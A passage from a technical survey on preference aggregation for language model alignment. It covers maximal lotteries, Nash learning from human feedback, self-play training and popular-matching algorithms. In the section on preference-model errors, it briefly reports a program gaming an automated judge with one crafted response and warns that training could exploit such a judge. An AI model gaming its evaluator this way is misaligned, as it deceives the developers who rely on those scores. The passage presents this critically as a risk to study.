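Population-consistency requires that if a rule selects the same lottery for two separate panels of annotators, it also selects that lottery for the combined panel. Composition-consistency applies to variants of one response, such as B and a reworded B′, that every annotator ranks next to each other. Adding B′ must not change the probability of any response other than B, and the rule must divide B's original probability between B and B′ as it would if they were the only candidates. For example, suppose A and B each had probability 1/2, and the rule would choose B over B′ with probability 2/3. After B′ is added, A has probability 1/2,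 B has 1/3 and B′ has 1/6.

Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets both conditions, given a few basic requirements. For example, copying the whole electorate must not change the outcome, and adding a single voter must be able to break any tie. The original 2016 version of the theorem described an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. The 2026 version covers panels with a finite number of voters and needs a weaker continuity condition.

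Both conditions are necessary. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and selects that voter's first choice, satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Cubing every margin before computing the lottery satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. In the example with A, B and C, cubing would change the probabilities from 50%, 25% and 25% to 80%, 10% and 10%.

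A second theorem replaces composition-consistency with two weaker conditions: variants of a response must not affect the probabilities of other responses, and a popular response must be among the outcomes the rule allows. Again, only maximal lotteries satisfy these conditions together with population-consistency and a technical condition. Maximin and Copeland's rule violate population-consistency. Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that every rule does so if it names winners without probabilities and always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists. Either rule could therefore choose the same response for two separate panels but not for the panels combined.

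The uniqueness proof requires infinitely many possible alternatives. Brandl and Brandt show that when the number is finite, other rules also satisfy the two main conditions. This limitation matters little for a language model, which can write more responses than anyone could list. How persuasive the result is depends mainly on whether one accepts the two conditions. Halpern and colleagues add a separate argument based on welfare guarantees, and caution that near-copies of a response, unlike exact copies, can change the lottery.

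### Training a policy by self-play

A developer can compute the lottery for a short list of candidates and sample from it. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so training has to approximate the lottery. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method for doing so, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), in 2023.

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model. This is a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that an annotator prefers the first. Because it gives no response a score of its own, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent:

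$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that an annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that this is the maximal lottery because a win probability is one half plus half the margin, so both versions of the game have the same best strategies. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* extends the result to annotators who are sometimes indifferent, provided they then pick each response with equal probability.

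The policy can serve as its own opponent. In self-play preference optimisation (SPO), one version of the method, each round has three steps:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response by its average chance of beating the others.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Unlike an ordinary reward, a response's score changes as the policy changes. Suppose the policy in the example gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C wins 56% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 44%, so training makes C more common. Once the policy gives mostly C, B has the highest score, and once it gives mostly B, A does. The policy can keep cycling around the lottery without converging to it.

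The average of the policies does settle. Suppose that over $T$ rounds no fixed response would have scored more than $\varepsilon$ higher, on average, than the policies actually used. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so for every response $y$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(y\succ\pi_t)\le\frac12+\varepsilon.$$

The left side is also $y$'s chance of beating a mixture that picks one of the $T$ policies at random for each reply. No response can therefore beat the mixture by more than $\varepsilon$, which shrinks over the rounds with good learning methods. To use the guarantee, a developer would have to keep all the policies or train a new one to imitate their mixture. The guarantee doesn't cover deploying only the last policy or the one with the best test score.

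### The penalty for leaving the base policy

Developers usually apply RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to both players. If $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium $\pi^*$, and it satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

This is the earlier RLHF formula with $\beta=1/\tau$ and the reward replaced by the chance of beating the policy itself. If the original policy gave A, B and C equal probability, the equilibria are as follows.

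| Weight of the penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=0.1$ | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| $\tau$ close to zero | 50% | 25% | 25% |

With a penalty, the equilibrium is generally no longer popular. At $\tau=0.1$, A beats it by about 51 to 49. The equilibrium can lose by much more when the original policy rarely gives the response that most annotators prefer. Suppose there are two responses, and 60% of annotators prefer the one that the original policy gives 1% of the time. The new policy gives that response about 3% of the time at $\tau=0.1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\tau=0.01$.

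The penalty helps training settle, so that with suitable methods both the latest policy and the average policy converge. However, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this requires careful, conservative updates and that the two-player problem is harder than RLHF's single minimisation.

Reducing the penalty creates another difficulty, because self-play learns only from sampled responses. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of samples a standard iterative method needs can grow exponentially in $1/\tau$. Their bound implies that at $\tau=0.01$, in the worst case, a policy trained on 900 million samples would still have a 95% chance of being well short of the equilibrium. They remove the exponential growth by using a second policy to find opponents that the existing data cover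 poorly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a practical version of this method, which outperformed the RLHF and NLHF methods they compared it with, using the same amount of compute.

### Experiments

The cleanest test of whether training reaches the lottery uses a toy problem. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model, to name its favourite colour. For each experiment they generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and a made-up voter at random. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model and standard reinforcement learning, and another with SPO. They did not penalise either copy for moving away from the original policy.

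| Voters' rankings | Reward model | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three blue, red, green; two red, green, blue | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three blue, red; two red, blue | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| One each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | One colour (green in this run) | About 33% each |

The first two rows reproduce the earlier Bradley–Terry result, in which the Condorcet winner lost first place because of a poor third response. Self-play gives blue in both rows.

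The cycle in the last row is weaker evidence. Its maximal lottery is uniform, but the self-play run also included a bonus for randomness and filled a tenth of each batch with the three colours in equal proportions, both of which push the policy towards equal shares. An uneven cycle, with a lottery such as 50%, 25% and 25%, would test whether self-play finds the right proportions. SPO also used vote shares directly from the data, so the experiment did not test whether a learned preference model can predict them for new responses.

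*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports a test on a realistic task, text summarisation. Responses from a model that Google DeepMind researchers trained with NLHF beat those from a model trained with RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons, as judged by another language model, PaLM 2.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested Direct Nash Optimization on everyday requests, using about 64,000 prompts divided among three rounds. In each round, the model wrote several responses per prompt, and GPT-4o added one and rated them all. Training then favoured the higher-rated response in pairs whose ratings differed by enough. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

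| Model | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 18.4% |

These gains are large but provide little evidence about maximal lotteries. GPT-4o rated each response, and ratings cannot form a cycle, so the comparisons for a prompt within each round had a consistent order. A win rate against one opponent also cannot show that no opponent beats the policy.

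GPT-4o supplied the ratings and model answers and also judged the results. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that a judge tends to favour models trained on its own output. When they instead used open-weight annotators from the same families as the models being trained, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%. All results come from single runs in 2024. Their versions of two rival methods produced models that scored below the untrained model, so they drew no conclusions about those methods.

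### Living with a random policy

A user may receive a response that a majority would replace. In the example, the model gives C a quarter of the time, although 70% of annotators prefer B. If someone could see each response the model draws and replace it with the one that beats it, the replacements would win 62.5% of the votes on average. Always giving A would do slightly better on this measure, since its replacement, C, wins only 60%.

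Every response in a cycle loses to another, so no rule can avoid the problem entirely. But no fixed response beats the lottery on average, whereas always giving C would beat always giving A. This guarantee is more useful for a model that answers the same kind of question millions of times than for someone who asks one important question once.

A developer could show several responses and let the user choose. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets a target that a model offering $k$ responses should win at least $k/(k+1)$ of comparisons against any model that offers one. Sampling repeatedly from the NLHF equilibrium does not reach this target. If annotators split 60–40 between two responses, the equilibrium always gives the majority's response. Offering that response twice still wins only 60% of comparisons against the other response, short of the two thirds required for two responses,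 while showing both would give every annotator the one they prefer.

The policy also has to stay random after training. Many applications lower the sampling temperature, which makes a model's most likely words even more likely. At a temperature of zero, a model choosing among three one-word answers with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% would always give the first, and C would then beat it by 60 to 40. Further training on a reward could have the same effect, because a large $\beta$ makes the policy almost certain to choose the response with the highest score, even if its lead is small, as in the earlier 60–40 example.

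Users may object to getting different answers when they ask the same question twice. The developer could make one draw for each user and prompt and reuse the result. This would not change the shares across all users or the expected votes, as long as the draw does not depend on the user's preferences.

### When the preference model is wrong

The lottery depends on estimated margins, but small errors in them do limited harm. If every estimated margin is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, a lottery that is maximal for the estimates has a true expected margin of at least $-\varepsilon$ against any rival. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,100 annotators who each rank four responses are enough to estimate all six pairwise vote shares to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The resulting lottery would then not lose to any response by more than 55 to 45. The developer doesn't need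 to identify the true winners of the closest votes, which was the expensive part of testing for a popular response.

The probabilities can still jump when the mix of voters changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which users compare three language models. English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish-speaking users agree on the first two comparisons but prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80 to 20, which makes a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the lottery always picks model 1. If they cast 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each. If the lottery for one mix is used on the other, it loses the combined vote by at most 50.6 to 49.4. But when the lottery always picks model 1, Spanish-speaking users get a model they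 would replace with model 3 by 80 to 20.

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst expected margin over all plausible mixes of users. If any mix of the two groups is plausible, the robust lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. Neither group then prefers any rival to this lottery by more than 60 to 40. However, the lottery is less popular than always using model 1, which both groups prefer by exactly that margin. On real votes from the LMArena leaderboard, the maximal lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread its choices over four models and raised the lowest win rate among four language groups.

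Larger errors are more dangerous because training pushes the policy toward responses that the preference model overrates. The model can misjudge responses unlike any that annotators have compared. Tsai and colleagues cite an extreme case from other researchers, in which a program that gave the same specially crafted response to every request reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. If a judge that can be fooled this way were used as the preference model, the equilibrium could consist of responses that no human majority would choose. Collecting new human comparisons of the policy's own responses in every round would reveal some of these errors, but it would take far more annotation than a fixed dataset.

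## Computing a popular outcome when choices are linked

A developer who can choose each response freely can settle every prompt separately, but capacity limits link the choices. Suppose a company has 300 users and runs three variants of a model, A, B and C, each with room for only 100 users. Giving one user a place on A then keeps another user off it. The same conflict arises if a company can afford to send only a tenth of its prompts to an expensive model, or if a story-writing system may use each plot only once.

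Such limits are unusual in reward modelling, because a policy can normally give the same response to a million people. Where they exist, the algorithms for popular matchings apply directly. If users rank the variants themselves, the users are the agents, the variants are houses with several places each, and there is one preference profile.

### First and second choices

Abraham and colleagues solved this problem for houses with one place each. Csáji uses a version by Manlove and Sng that allows any number of places. In that version, a user's first house is the one at the top of her list, and a house's admirers are the users who rank it first. If her first house has room for all its admirers, it is also her pseudo-second house. Otherwise, her pseudo-second house is the highest one on her list that has more places than admirers. Such a house always exists because the method ends every list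 with a last resort that has room for everyone and represents getting nothing.

An assignment is popular exactly when it meets two conditions:

- every user gets either her first house or her pseudo-second house
- every house with at least as many admirers as places is full, and only its admirers live there.

These conditions are enough because each vote for a rival assignment comes with a separate vote against it. A user who prefers the rival must currently be in her pseudo-second house, and the rival must move her to a house she likes better. Every house she likes better is the first choice of at least as many users as it has places, so it is already full of users who have their first choice. One of them has to leave to make room for her, and that user votes against the rival.

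The conditions are also necessary. Suppose someone holds a place in a crowded house but is not one of its admirers. Moving her to her own first house and giving her place to an admirer who lacks one benefits two people and evicts at most one other, so the original assignment was not popular. A similar exchange shows that an assignment is not popular if it puts someone below her pseudo-second house.

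These conditions give a fast algorithm. It builds a reduced graph that joins each user only to her first and pseudo-second houses, then uses a standard matching algorithm to test whether all users can get places at once. If they cannot, no assignment is popular. Otherwise, the algorithm fills any empty place in a crowded house by moving in a user who ranks that house first, and the resulting assignment is popular.

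In the earlier example, three agents all rank house $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third. Nobody ranks $b$ first, so $b$ is everyone's pseudo-second house. The reduced graph connects the three agents only to $a$ and $b$, which have one place each. This leaves one agent out, so the algorithm returns that no popular assignment exists. House $c$ is empty, but the first condition rules it out because it is nobody's first or pseudo-second house. If $a$ had two places, assigning two agents to $a$ and the third to $b$ would be popular.

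In the example with three variants, suppose all 300 users rank A first. A has 100 places, so 200 users must go elsewhere, and each must get her second choice, B or C. A popular assignment therefore exists only if at least 100 users rank B second and at least 100 rank C second. If 250 rank B second and 50 rank C second, only 50 users can go to C without breaking the conditions, so no assignment is popular. Adding 50 places to B would make a popular assignment possible.

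When each house has one place and nobody is indifferent between houses, the matching test is especially simple. If only one agent can take a house, the algorithm gives it to that agent, and it repeats this step until no such house remains. Each remaining house has at least two possible takers, and each remaining agent has exactly two possible houses, so there cannot be more houses than agents. If there are fewer houses than agents, the test fails. If the numbers are equal, the graph consists of closed loops, and every agent can get a house by taking the next one around her loop. The algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the input.

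Abraham and colleagues also ran simulations to see how often a popular assignment exists. For each setting, they generated 1,000 random markets with ten agents and ten houses. In some settings, each entry on a preference list had a fixed chance of tying with the one before it.

| Houses on each list | No ties | 40% chance of a tie | 80% chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
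| 5 | 68.1% | 91.5% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 89.0% | 100% |

Ties make a popular assignment more likely because people who are indifferent do not vote for a change. *The Popular Dimension of Matchings* cites a proof by Mahdian that, without ties, a large random market almost certainly has no popular assignment unless houses considerably outnumber agents. A company with a few large variants is in a different position because many users compete for each variant and their second choices are likely to differ.

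### Adding up several annotators' votes

A company could also assign prompts instead of users to variants, and ask annotators which variant answers each prompt better. The prompts are then the agents, and each annotator supplies a full preference profile. For a prompt $x$, let $w_x(y,y')$ be the majority margin, in votes, of variant $y$'s answer over that of $y'$. An assignment $f$ is sum-popular if, for every rival assignment $g$, the sum of $w_x(f(x),g(x))$ over all prompts is at least zero.

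Capacity limits make the size of each margin important. Without them, a popular policy had to be unbeaten at each prompt, so the number of people who judged a prompt did not matter. Now suppose only one of two prompts can be assigned variant A, and the other must get B. Among 500 annotators of the first prompt, 255 prefer A and 245 prefer B. All five annotators of the second prompt prefer A. Giving A to the first prompt wins because its margin of ten votes exceeds the second prompt's margin of five, even though the first prompt's annotators are almost evenly split. A developer can avoid this distortion by having the same annotators judge every prompt, as Csáji's model assumes.

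The first-house algorithm cannot handle summed votes because it counts one vote for each agent and needs every agent to have a first choice. A prompt may have no first choice if its annotators' majorities form a cycle. With only two annotators and no ties in their rankings, every margin is 2, 0 or −2. A margin is nonzero only when both annotators prefer the same option, so the nonzero margins cannot form a cycle. They give a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. *Arborescences, Colorful Forests, and Popularity* (2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for such preferences. Three annotators can produce a cycle, so Csáji extended that algorithm to any whole-number margins.

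The extended algorithm works for capacity limits and for any other limit that forms a matroid. A matroid is a rule that permits some sets and forbids others, where every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and where, if one permitted set is larger than another, adding to the smaller set some member found only in the larger one gives another permitted set.

Here the sets consist of prompt–variant pairs, and a set is permitted if no variant exceeds its capacity. The second property holds because, if one permitted set is larger than another, some variant appears more often in the larger set, so one of its pairs can be added from there to the smaller set without exceeding its capacity. The rule that each prompt gets at most one variant also defines a matroid. A complete assignment for $r$ prompts is a set of $r$ pairs that both rules permit. Finding the best set that two matroids both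 permit is called weighted matroid intersection, which has standard polynomial-time algorithms.

### Levels as a certificate

Csáji's algorithm gives every prompt–variant pair a whole-number level $\ell(x,y)$. The levels prove that an assignment $f$ is popular if they meet two conditions. The first condition is that, for every prompt $x$ and variant $y$,

$$\ell(x,f(x))-\ell(x,y)\;\ge\; w_x(y,f(x)).$$

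For example, a variant that beats the assigned one by three votes must be at least three levels lower. The second condition is that $f$ is full at every level, meaning that for each $i$, it uses as many pairs from levels 1 to $i$ as the capacity limits permit.

For any rival assignment $g$, adding up the first condition over all prompts gives

$$\sum_x w_x(g(x),f(x))\;\le\;\sum_x \ell(x,f(x))-\sum_x \ell(x,g(x))\;\le\;0.$$

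The left side is the rival's lead in votes. The last step follows from the second condition, because $g$ cannot use more low-level pairs than $f$, so $g$'s levels cannot add up to less than $f$'s. Therefore, no rival can win. Csáji uses linear-programming duality to prove the converse, that every popular assignment has such a set of levels.

The algorithm searches for the levels and the assignment together. It starts with every pair at level 1 and repeats these steps:

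1. Keep only the admissible pairs, those that meet the first condition against every other variant for the same prompt.
2. From these, choose a set that both matroids permit, with as many pairs as possible at level 1, then as many as possible at levels 1 and 2 together, and so on.
3. If the chosen set is full at every level, return it as a popular assignment.
4. Otherwise, find the lowest level $i$ at which it falls short. Look at the chosen pairs from levels 1 to $i$, and move up by one level every pair at level $i$ that the capacity limits would allow one to add to them.

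The three agents with identical rankings are a small test case. There is one profile, so every margin is 1 or −1, and each house has the same level for all three.

| Round | Levels of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Admissible houses | Houses that move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | $a$ | $b$ and $c$ |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | $a$ and $b$ | $c$ |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | $b$ and $c$ | $a$ |
| 4 | 2, 2, 3 | $a$ and $c$ | $b$ |
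| 5 | 2, 3, 3 | $a$ and $b$ | $c$ |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4 | $b$ and $c$ | $a$ |
| 7 | 3, 3, 4 | $a$ and $c$ | $b$ |
| 8 | 3, 4, 4 | $a$ and $b$ | $c$ |

The three agents have at most two admissible houses in any round. From the second round on, the same three situations repeat one level higher each time, and would repeat forever without a stopping rule. If house $a$ had two places, the second round would put two agents in $a$ and one in $b$, and the algorithm would return that assignment.

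The stopping rule relies on Csáji's proof that a popular assignment never needs more than $(r+1)W$ levels, where $W$ is the largest margin. If a popular assignment exists, the algorithm never raises a pair above its level in that assignment's certificate, so needing more than $(r+1)W$ levels proves that none exists. In the example, $r=3$ and $W=1$, so the limit is four levels. The eighth round would move $c$ to a fifth level, so the algorithm stops.

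The same limit bounds the running time. For each level $i$, the capacity limits set a maximum number of pairs that can be chosen together from levels 1 to $i$. This maximum starts at $r$ for each of the $(r+1)W$ possible levels, and every round lowers it for at least one level. There are therefore at most $r(r+1)W$ rounds, each with one call to a matroid-intersection algorithm.

### Why the annotators must be listed

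A bound that grows with $W$ may not be polynomial in the length of the input. A margin of a million votes takes only seven digits to write, so if the input contained only vote totals, the number of rounds could be exponential in the input's length. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial. But if the input lists $k$ annotators with their rankings, each annotator adds at most one vote to any margin, so $W$ is at most $k$. The input has at least $k$ entries, so the running time is polynomial.

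A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. For 100 prompts and 500 annotators, the bound is 5,050,000 calls to a matroid-intersection algorithm. Checking a proposed assignment takes much less computation. The check gives each prompt–variant pair a weight equal to the number of votes by which the proposed variant for that prompt beats the variant in the pair, then finds the complete assignment with the lowest total weight. The proposal is sum-popular if this total is not negative. A developer could therefore guess a good assignment, such as the one that maximises the annotators' average rating, and run the full algorithm only if the guess fails the check.

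For a single prompt, the algorithm checks whether any response is unbeaten, which is the test a developer would use anyway. When every response is at level 1, the admissible responses are exactly those that no other response beats. If there is one, the first round returns it. If there is none, all responses move up together, and the remaining rounds repeat the same failed test until the algorithm reaches its limit of $2W$ levels. The algorithm works similarly for several prompts if every response has room for all of them. The first round then finds an unbeaten response for each prompt whenever each prompt has one.

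### When no assignment is popular

Brandt and colleagues explain that each fallback for a cycle among listed responses has a counterpart for assignments, though it can be much harder to compute. A developer can look at every margin when the list of responses is short, but there are usually too many assignments to do the same.

| Majority notion | Listed responses to one prompt | Assignments, with one ranking per agent |
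|---|---|---|
| Unbeaten outcome | Weak Condorcet winner: easy to read from the margins | Popular assignment: polynomial time |
| Outcome with the narrowest worst defeat | Maximin winner: easy to read from the margins | Least unpopular assignment: NP-hard |
| Lottery that no rival beats on average | Maximal lottery: polynomial time | Mixed popular assignment: polynomial time |
| Outcome with the best record of wins | Copeland winner: easy to count | Copeland winner: complexity unknown |

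McCutchen (2008), in *The Least-Unpopularity-Factor and Least-Unpopularity-Margin Criteria*, proved the hardness result in the second row. He defined an assignment's unpopularity margin as the largest number of votes by which any rival beats it. This margin is quick to compute for a given assignment, but finding an assignment with the smallest margin is NP-hard even without ties.

His proof starts from 3-satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. He represents each condition with a small group of people and positions that adds extra votes against the assignment if the condition fails. Finding the least unpopular assignment would therefore show whether all the conditions can hold at once. He also considered the ratio of votes for the rival to votes against it, which is also NP-hard to minimise.

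Mixed assignments avoid this difficulty. The expected vote between two lotteries over assignments depends only on how likely each agent is to get each house, so the linear program uses one probability for each agent-house pair instead of one for each assignment. A standard method turns these probabilities back into a lottery over assignments. The same program works for summed votes, even if they contain cycles, because the margins appear in it only as coefficients. A company that finds no popular assignment of prompts to variants can still compute a popular mixed assignment.

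The complexity of finding a Copeland winner is an open question for assignments. *Semi-Popular Matchings and Copeland Winners* (Kavitha and Vaish, 2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard in a more general setting, where any two agents may share a room. The paper also considers a weaker standard, semi-popularity, which requires only that a matching does not lose to most other matchings.

For houses, semi-popularity is easy to achieve. Brandt and colleagues prove that an assignment is semi-popular if no other assignment would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Letting the agents pick houses in any fixed order produces such an assignment. The proof pairs each alternative assignment with the one that passes the houses between agents in the opposite direction, and shows that if one of the two beats the original, the original beats the other. But semi-popularity may not narrow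 the choice at all, since all six assignments in the three-agent example are semi-popular.

Another fallback for listed responses was the smallest group whose members beat everything outside it. Brandt and colleagues show that this group, the top cycle, is nearly useless for assignments. With $n\ge5$ agents and as many houses, it contains one assignment, two assignments, or all but at most two of the $n!$ possible assignments. It contains only one when all the agents have different first choices, so there is no conflict to resolve. In most other cases, a series of votes can lead from almost any assignment to almost any other, even though the current assignment never wins a vote. In one of their examples, an assignment gives several of seven agents their least preferred house, yet such votes can lead to it from any other assignment.

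If a company can double every capacity, there is always an assignment that no assignment within the old limits can beat. *The Popular Dimension of Matchings* proves that there is always a pair of assignments that no third assignment can beat, if each agent compares the third with the better of her two houses. The paper's algorithm gives each agent a house in only one of the two assignments and uses each house at most twice, so doubling the capacities allows the two to be combined into one. In the three-agent example, two agents would get $a$ and the third would get $b$. Any rival within the old limits can give $a$ to only one agent, so it makes at most one agent better off and at least one worse off.

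*Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026) extends the guarantee for pairs to matroid limits, under a slightly weaker standard that counts indifferent agents as supporters of the pair. If preferences are partial orders, however, the number of assignments needed can grow with the square root of the number of agents, or linearly under matroid limits. Summing even two annotators' votes produces partial orders, so a developer who sums votes cannot assume that doubling capacity will be enough.

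All of these results add up votes agent by agent. The problem changes again if each annotator instead casts one vote on the whole matching. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (Boehmer and Dierking, 2026) studies elections whose candidates are matchings, under three models of how voters value them. Deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is tractable in some of the models and intractable in others, and small changes to a model can determine which.

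### Shared reward parameters

Reward models link choices because one set of parameters produces the scores for all prompts, not because of capacity limits. Csáji's algorithm does not generally cover this case, because shared parameters need not form a matroid.

Suppose two prompts each have a short, a medium and a long response, with the same three lengths for both prompts. The reward model has one parameter, an ideal length $c$, and scores a response by $-(\text{length}-c)^2$. Unless there is a tie, the highest-scoring responses to the two prompts are both short, both medium or both long.

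Let $S_i$, $M_i$ and $L_i$ be the short, medium and long responses at prompt $i$. If a matroid described this limit, it would permit $\{M_1,M_2\}$ and the smaller set $\{S_1\}$. By the second property of a matroid, one could then add $M_1$ or $M_2$ to $\{S_1\}$. Adding $M_2$ would give a policy of mixed lengths, which the reward model cannot produce, so the matroid would have to permit $\{S_1,M_1\}$. (The separate rule of one response per prompt would exclude that set later.) By the same property, one could add $S_1$ or $M_1$ to the smaller set $\{L_2\}$, but both choices mix lengths, so no matroid can describe the limit.

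Shared parameters can also create a cycle even when no single prompt has one. Suppose three annotators rank short, medium and long responses to two prompts. At the first prompt, two annotators rank them short, medium, long, and the third ranks them long, short, medium. At the second prompt, the first two rank them medium, long, short, and the third keeps the same ranking. The table gives the vote lead in each comparison.

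| | Short over medium | Medium over long | Long over short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Prompt 2 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Both prompts | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The Condorcet winner is the short response at prompt 1 and the medium response at prompt 2. If a developer can choose each response freely, the policy that gives these two responses is popular. But the reward model can produce only three policies, which give short, medium or long responses to both prompts. These form a cycle, since the short policy beats the medium one, the medium policy beats the long one, and the long policy beats the short one.

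If a reward has very few parameters, a developer can check by brute force whether it can produce a popular policy. With a linear reward, each pair of responses to the same prompt divides the possible weights into those that favour one response and those that favour the other. Together, these divisions split the weights into regions, and the policy stays the same within each region. For 100 prompts with four responses each, there are 600 divisions, which create at most 1,200 regions if the reward uses two features, 359,402 if it uses three, and about $5\times10^{19}$ if it uses ten. The developer could list all the policies with two features and compare them directly, but the last layer of a typical reward model has thousands of features. For such a model, it is more practical to find the unbeaten response at each prompt from the annotators' votes, fit the reward to those choices, and count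 how many of them it reproduces.

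## Which hardness results apply to reward learning

The algorithm for capacity limits takes every annotator's rankings as given and adds up the votes. The same paper by Csáji also covers markets in which preferences are uncertain or change from one situation to another, and many of those problems are NP-complete. Reward learning mostly avoids this difficulty, even though annotators disagree and give noisy answers, but some tasks close to finding a popular response are hard.

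### Four kinds of varying preferences

Csáji studies four ways in which preferences can vary:

- Under independent uncertainty, each agent has a set of possible preference lists, and any combination may occur. A hundred agents with two possible lists each have about $10^{30}$ possible profiles.
- With several profiles, the input contains a short list of complete profiles, such as one for each scenario.
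- With bounded swaps, each agent reports one list, and her true list may differ from it by at most $k$ swaps of neighbouring entries.
- With summed votes, the input again lists several profiles, but the votes from all of them go into one total.

The goal in the first three models is a certainly popular matching, one that is popular in every profile considered possible. The goal in the last model is a sum-popular matching. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the required matching exists in each model.

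| Kind of variation | One-sided market, popular | Two-sided market, popular | Two-sided market, dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uncertainty | Polynomial | NP-complete with two lists per agent | Polynomial |
| Several profiles | Polynomial | NP-complete with two profiles | NP-complete with two profiles |
| Bounded swaps | Polynomial | NP-complete with one swap per agent | Polynomial |
| Summed votes | Polynomial | NP-complete with two profiles | NP-complete with two profiles |

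A dominant matching is a popular matching that also strictly beats every matching with more pairs. In reward learning, every policy answers every prompt, so no policy is larger than another and every popular policy is automatically dominant.

An earlier version of the paper solved the summed-votes problem in one-sided markets only for two profiles and left the case of three or more open. The current version's level algorithm solves that case.

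In one-sided markets, Csáji finds certainly popular assignments by using the first and pseudo-second houses described earlier. For listed profiles, the algorithm builds each profile's reduced graph and keeps only the links that appear in all of them. If enough agents rank a house first in some profile to fill it, the algorithm also removes that house's links to all other agents. It then searches for an assignment that uses only the remaining links, gives every agent a house and fills every house that met this condition. Independent uncertainty allows too many profiles to check one by one, but the algorithm only has to determine which agents certainly rank each house first and which possibly do.

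Bounded swaps reduce to independent uncertainty. If an agent's reported list may be wrong by up to $k$ swaps, the worst case for a matching against a given rival is that her current partner moves down $k$ places. For example, if she reports $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4$, is matched to $v_1$ and $k = 2$, her worst list is $v_2, v_3, v_1, v_4$. So we only need to consider her reported list and one extra list for each possible partner.

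### How two profiles make a two-sided market hard

A two-sided market without ties always has a popular matching, but Faenza, Powers and Zhang proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some popular matching pairs a given agent $x$ with a given agent $y$ and also gives a third agent $z$ a partner. Csáji adds five agents to such a market and chooses two profiles so that any matching popular in both must meet these conditions.

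Two of the new agents, $p$ and $q$, ensure that $z$ gets one of its original partners. Agent $p$ can pair with $z$ or $q$, while $q$ can pair only with $p$. Agent $z$ ranks $p$ below all its original partners. Agent $p$ prefers $z$ in the first profile and $q$ in the second. Now suppose a matching gives $z$ none of its original partners.

- If $z$ has $p$, then $q$ is alone. In the second profile, moving $p$ to $q$ pleases $p$ and $q$ and displeases only $z$.
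- If $z$ is alone, moving $p$ to $z$ in the first profile pleases $p$ and $z$ and displeases at most $q$.

Either way, the matching loses in one of the two profiles.

The other three new agents force $x$ and $y$ together. $x$ and $y$ rank each other first, and $x$ has only one other possible partner, $a$. If a popular matching separates $x$ and $y$, both must still have partners, so $x$ is matched with $a$ and $y$ with some other agent, $b$. Csáji gives $a$ and $b$ new possible partners, whom they prefer to $x$ and $y$ in the second profile. All four then prefer a rival matching that pairs $x$ with $y$ and moves $a$ and $b$ to their new partners, and this rival wins by at least two votes.

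In the first profile, $b$ ranks its new partner last, and a matching that was unpopular in the original market remains unpopular after the new agents are added. A matching popular in both profiles therefore gives a popular matching of the original market that meets the requirements. Conversely, any such matching extends to one that is popular in both profiles and in every mixture of them, so the proof also covers independent uncertainty. All the agents whose preferences change are on the same side of the market.

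The hardness proof for summed votes is much shorter. In two-sided markets with ties, it is NP-hard to decide whether a popular matching exists, even if every agent either has a strict ranking or is indifferent among all her possible partners. Csáji gives each indifferent agent some ranking in the first profile and the reverse ranking in the second. Whenever she moves from one partner to another, her two votes cancel, as if she had abstained.

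### Annotators as profiles

When prompts take the place of agents, each annotator supplies one complete profile. A certainly popular assignment must then be popular under each annotator's profile alone, which is a much stricter condition than majority rule requires.

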